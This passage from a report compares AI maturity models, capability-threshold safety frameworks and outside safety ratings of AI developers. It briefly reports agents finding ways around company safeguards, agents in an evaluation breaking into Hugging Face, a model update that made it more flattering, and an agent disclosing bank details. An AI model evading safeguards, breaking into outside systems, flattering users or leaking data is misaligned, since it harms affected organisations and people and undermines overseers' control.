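| Expected damage | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Maturity level | 4 | 4 |

In the second year, the company runs more agents and gives them wider permissions because they have become more useful. The agents also find more ways around the company's safeguards. The staff work as carefully as before, but the expected damage is 40 times higher. To keep the expected damage at $100,000, the company would have to stop 99.5% of the attempts.

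Cybersecurity has a milder form of this problem, because criminals improve too. But a company that upgrades its AI agents is itself putting a more capable potential threat inside its systems, and it can do so every few months.

Defenders of maturity models can reply that a mature organisation would notice the change and respond. Dotan and colleagues include adapting to changes in the product and its surroundings among their six signs of robust work, and Reuel and colleagues' top level requires companies to adapt their safeguards to new risks. This reply is reasonable if assessors check that the company strengthened its protection after each upgrade, but weaker if they only check that it holds an annual review. The Cloud Security Alliance considers a yearly reassessment reasonable, with quarterly checks on the most important gaps for larger or riskier programmes. A supplier that updates its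 AI model six times a year would make six changes between yearly reassessments, and one or two between quarterly checks.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced AI models have tried to solve this problem by tying safeguards to what a model can do. Their policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, name dangerous capabilities in advance and state which protections the company must have once a model reaches them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

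Anthropic's version from that year, for example, set "AI safety levels" that Ee and colleagues say were modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the large language models of 2023. Level 3 was for future models that could make a biological attack or cyberattack substantially easier, or that could act on their own to a limited extent. Level 4 and above were for more extreme and still speculative dangers.

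Anthropic's levels rise as an AI model becomes more dangerous and needs stronger protections, whereas maturity levels rise as a company improves its work. A biology laboratory has to consider both how dangerous a germ is, which determines the necessary precautions, and whether its staff follow those precautions.

| | Maturity level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The organisation's practices | What the AI model can do |
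| What happens when the AI model becomes more capable | Nothing, until someone reassesses the organisation | The company must add safeguards once the model crosses the threshold |
| Typical failure | Good paperwork and weak protection | A vague threshold, or one that the company relaxes |

Thresholds don't cover every behavioural failure. The GPT-4o update made the model more flattering rather than more capable, so a test for dangerous capabilities would have given no reason to stop it. The complaints agent could also disclose bank details while well below level 3.

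They also depend on developers keeping promises they wrote themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reports that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and clear rules for when extra safeguards apply. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the index's next edition had concluded by July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. If a company can move a threshold when an AI model approaches it, that threshold offers little more protection than an unchanged maturity level.

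### Outside ratings of developers

Outsiders have started to grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks expert reviewers to assess companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that, of the nine companies in the summer edition, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

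SaferAI, another non-profit, rated the maturity of developers' risk management in 2025. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and none did better than "weak". Google's rating reflected its promises as well as its work. SaferAI's founder explained that the company had done some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies.

Outside ratings have a clear advantage over self-assessment because the company doesn't choose its own grade. They also allow comparisons between companies and can embarrass those with the lowest scores. But reviewers depend heavily on what companies disclose, and eWeek notes that the scores don't certify how safely any individual AI model performs in use.

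The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a wider range of evaluations than its competitors. Axios reported the results on 7 July. Four days later, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations began breaking into Hugging Face. The reviewers could hardly have known about the alert of 27 June, and a company can be good at assessing AI models but poor at containing them. But a reader who used the ranking to predict which company would avoid a serious accident would have been badly misled.

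### The case for ordinary companies

The objections above are weaker for most companies, because they don't train AI models. A water utility can't change how its supplier trains a model or set a capability threshold, but it can decide which agents to use, what they may access, who watches them and who may switch them off. These are mostly organisational decisions, which maturity models cover fairly well.

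Many companies also have basic gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance describes security managers who discover that the business has already given every employee an AI assistant and approved several agents, sometimes before telling the security team. Such a company would gain a lot from a complete list of its AI systems, which both the AISMM and the NIST-based questionnaire call for. When a supplier announces that an update has made its AI model easier to attack, a company with a list can find the affected agents that afternoon, much as a technician with a good equipment list could find Log4j.

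GTSC took part in the CMMI AIM pilot. In ISACA's *How CMMI AI Maturity Shaped GTSC's AI Strategy*, the company recalls that AI was "everywhere at GTSC and nowhere at the organizational level". After the assessment, it appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first AI security policy, put approved AI tools under central management, added AI to its quality audits and began training staff according to their roles. ISACA owns the organisation that sells the assessment, and the results that GTSC reports are mostly about speed, such as finishing a project in one month that it had expected to take three or four without AI. But the changes in how GTSC manages AI give it a much better chance of noticing a misbehaving agent and knowing who should deal with it.

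GTSC advises other companies to look for gaps rather than aim for a good score, and to treat each gap as a risk to address. Dotan and colleagues want people to use their questionnaire the same way. This approach avoids most of the problems with levels, because a missing off-switch is worth fixing whether the company is at level 2 or level 4. But when a customer, an insurer or a regulator asks for the level, the company has a reason to prefer the assessor who finds the fewest gaps.
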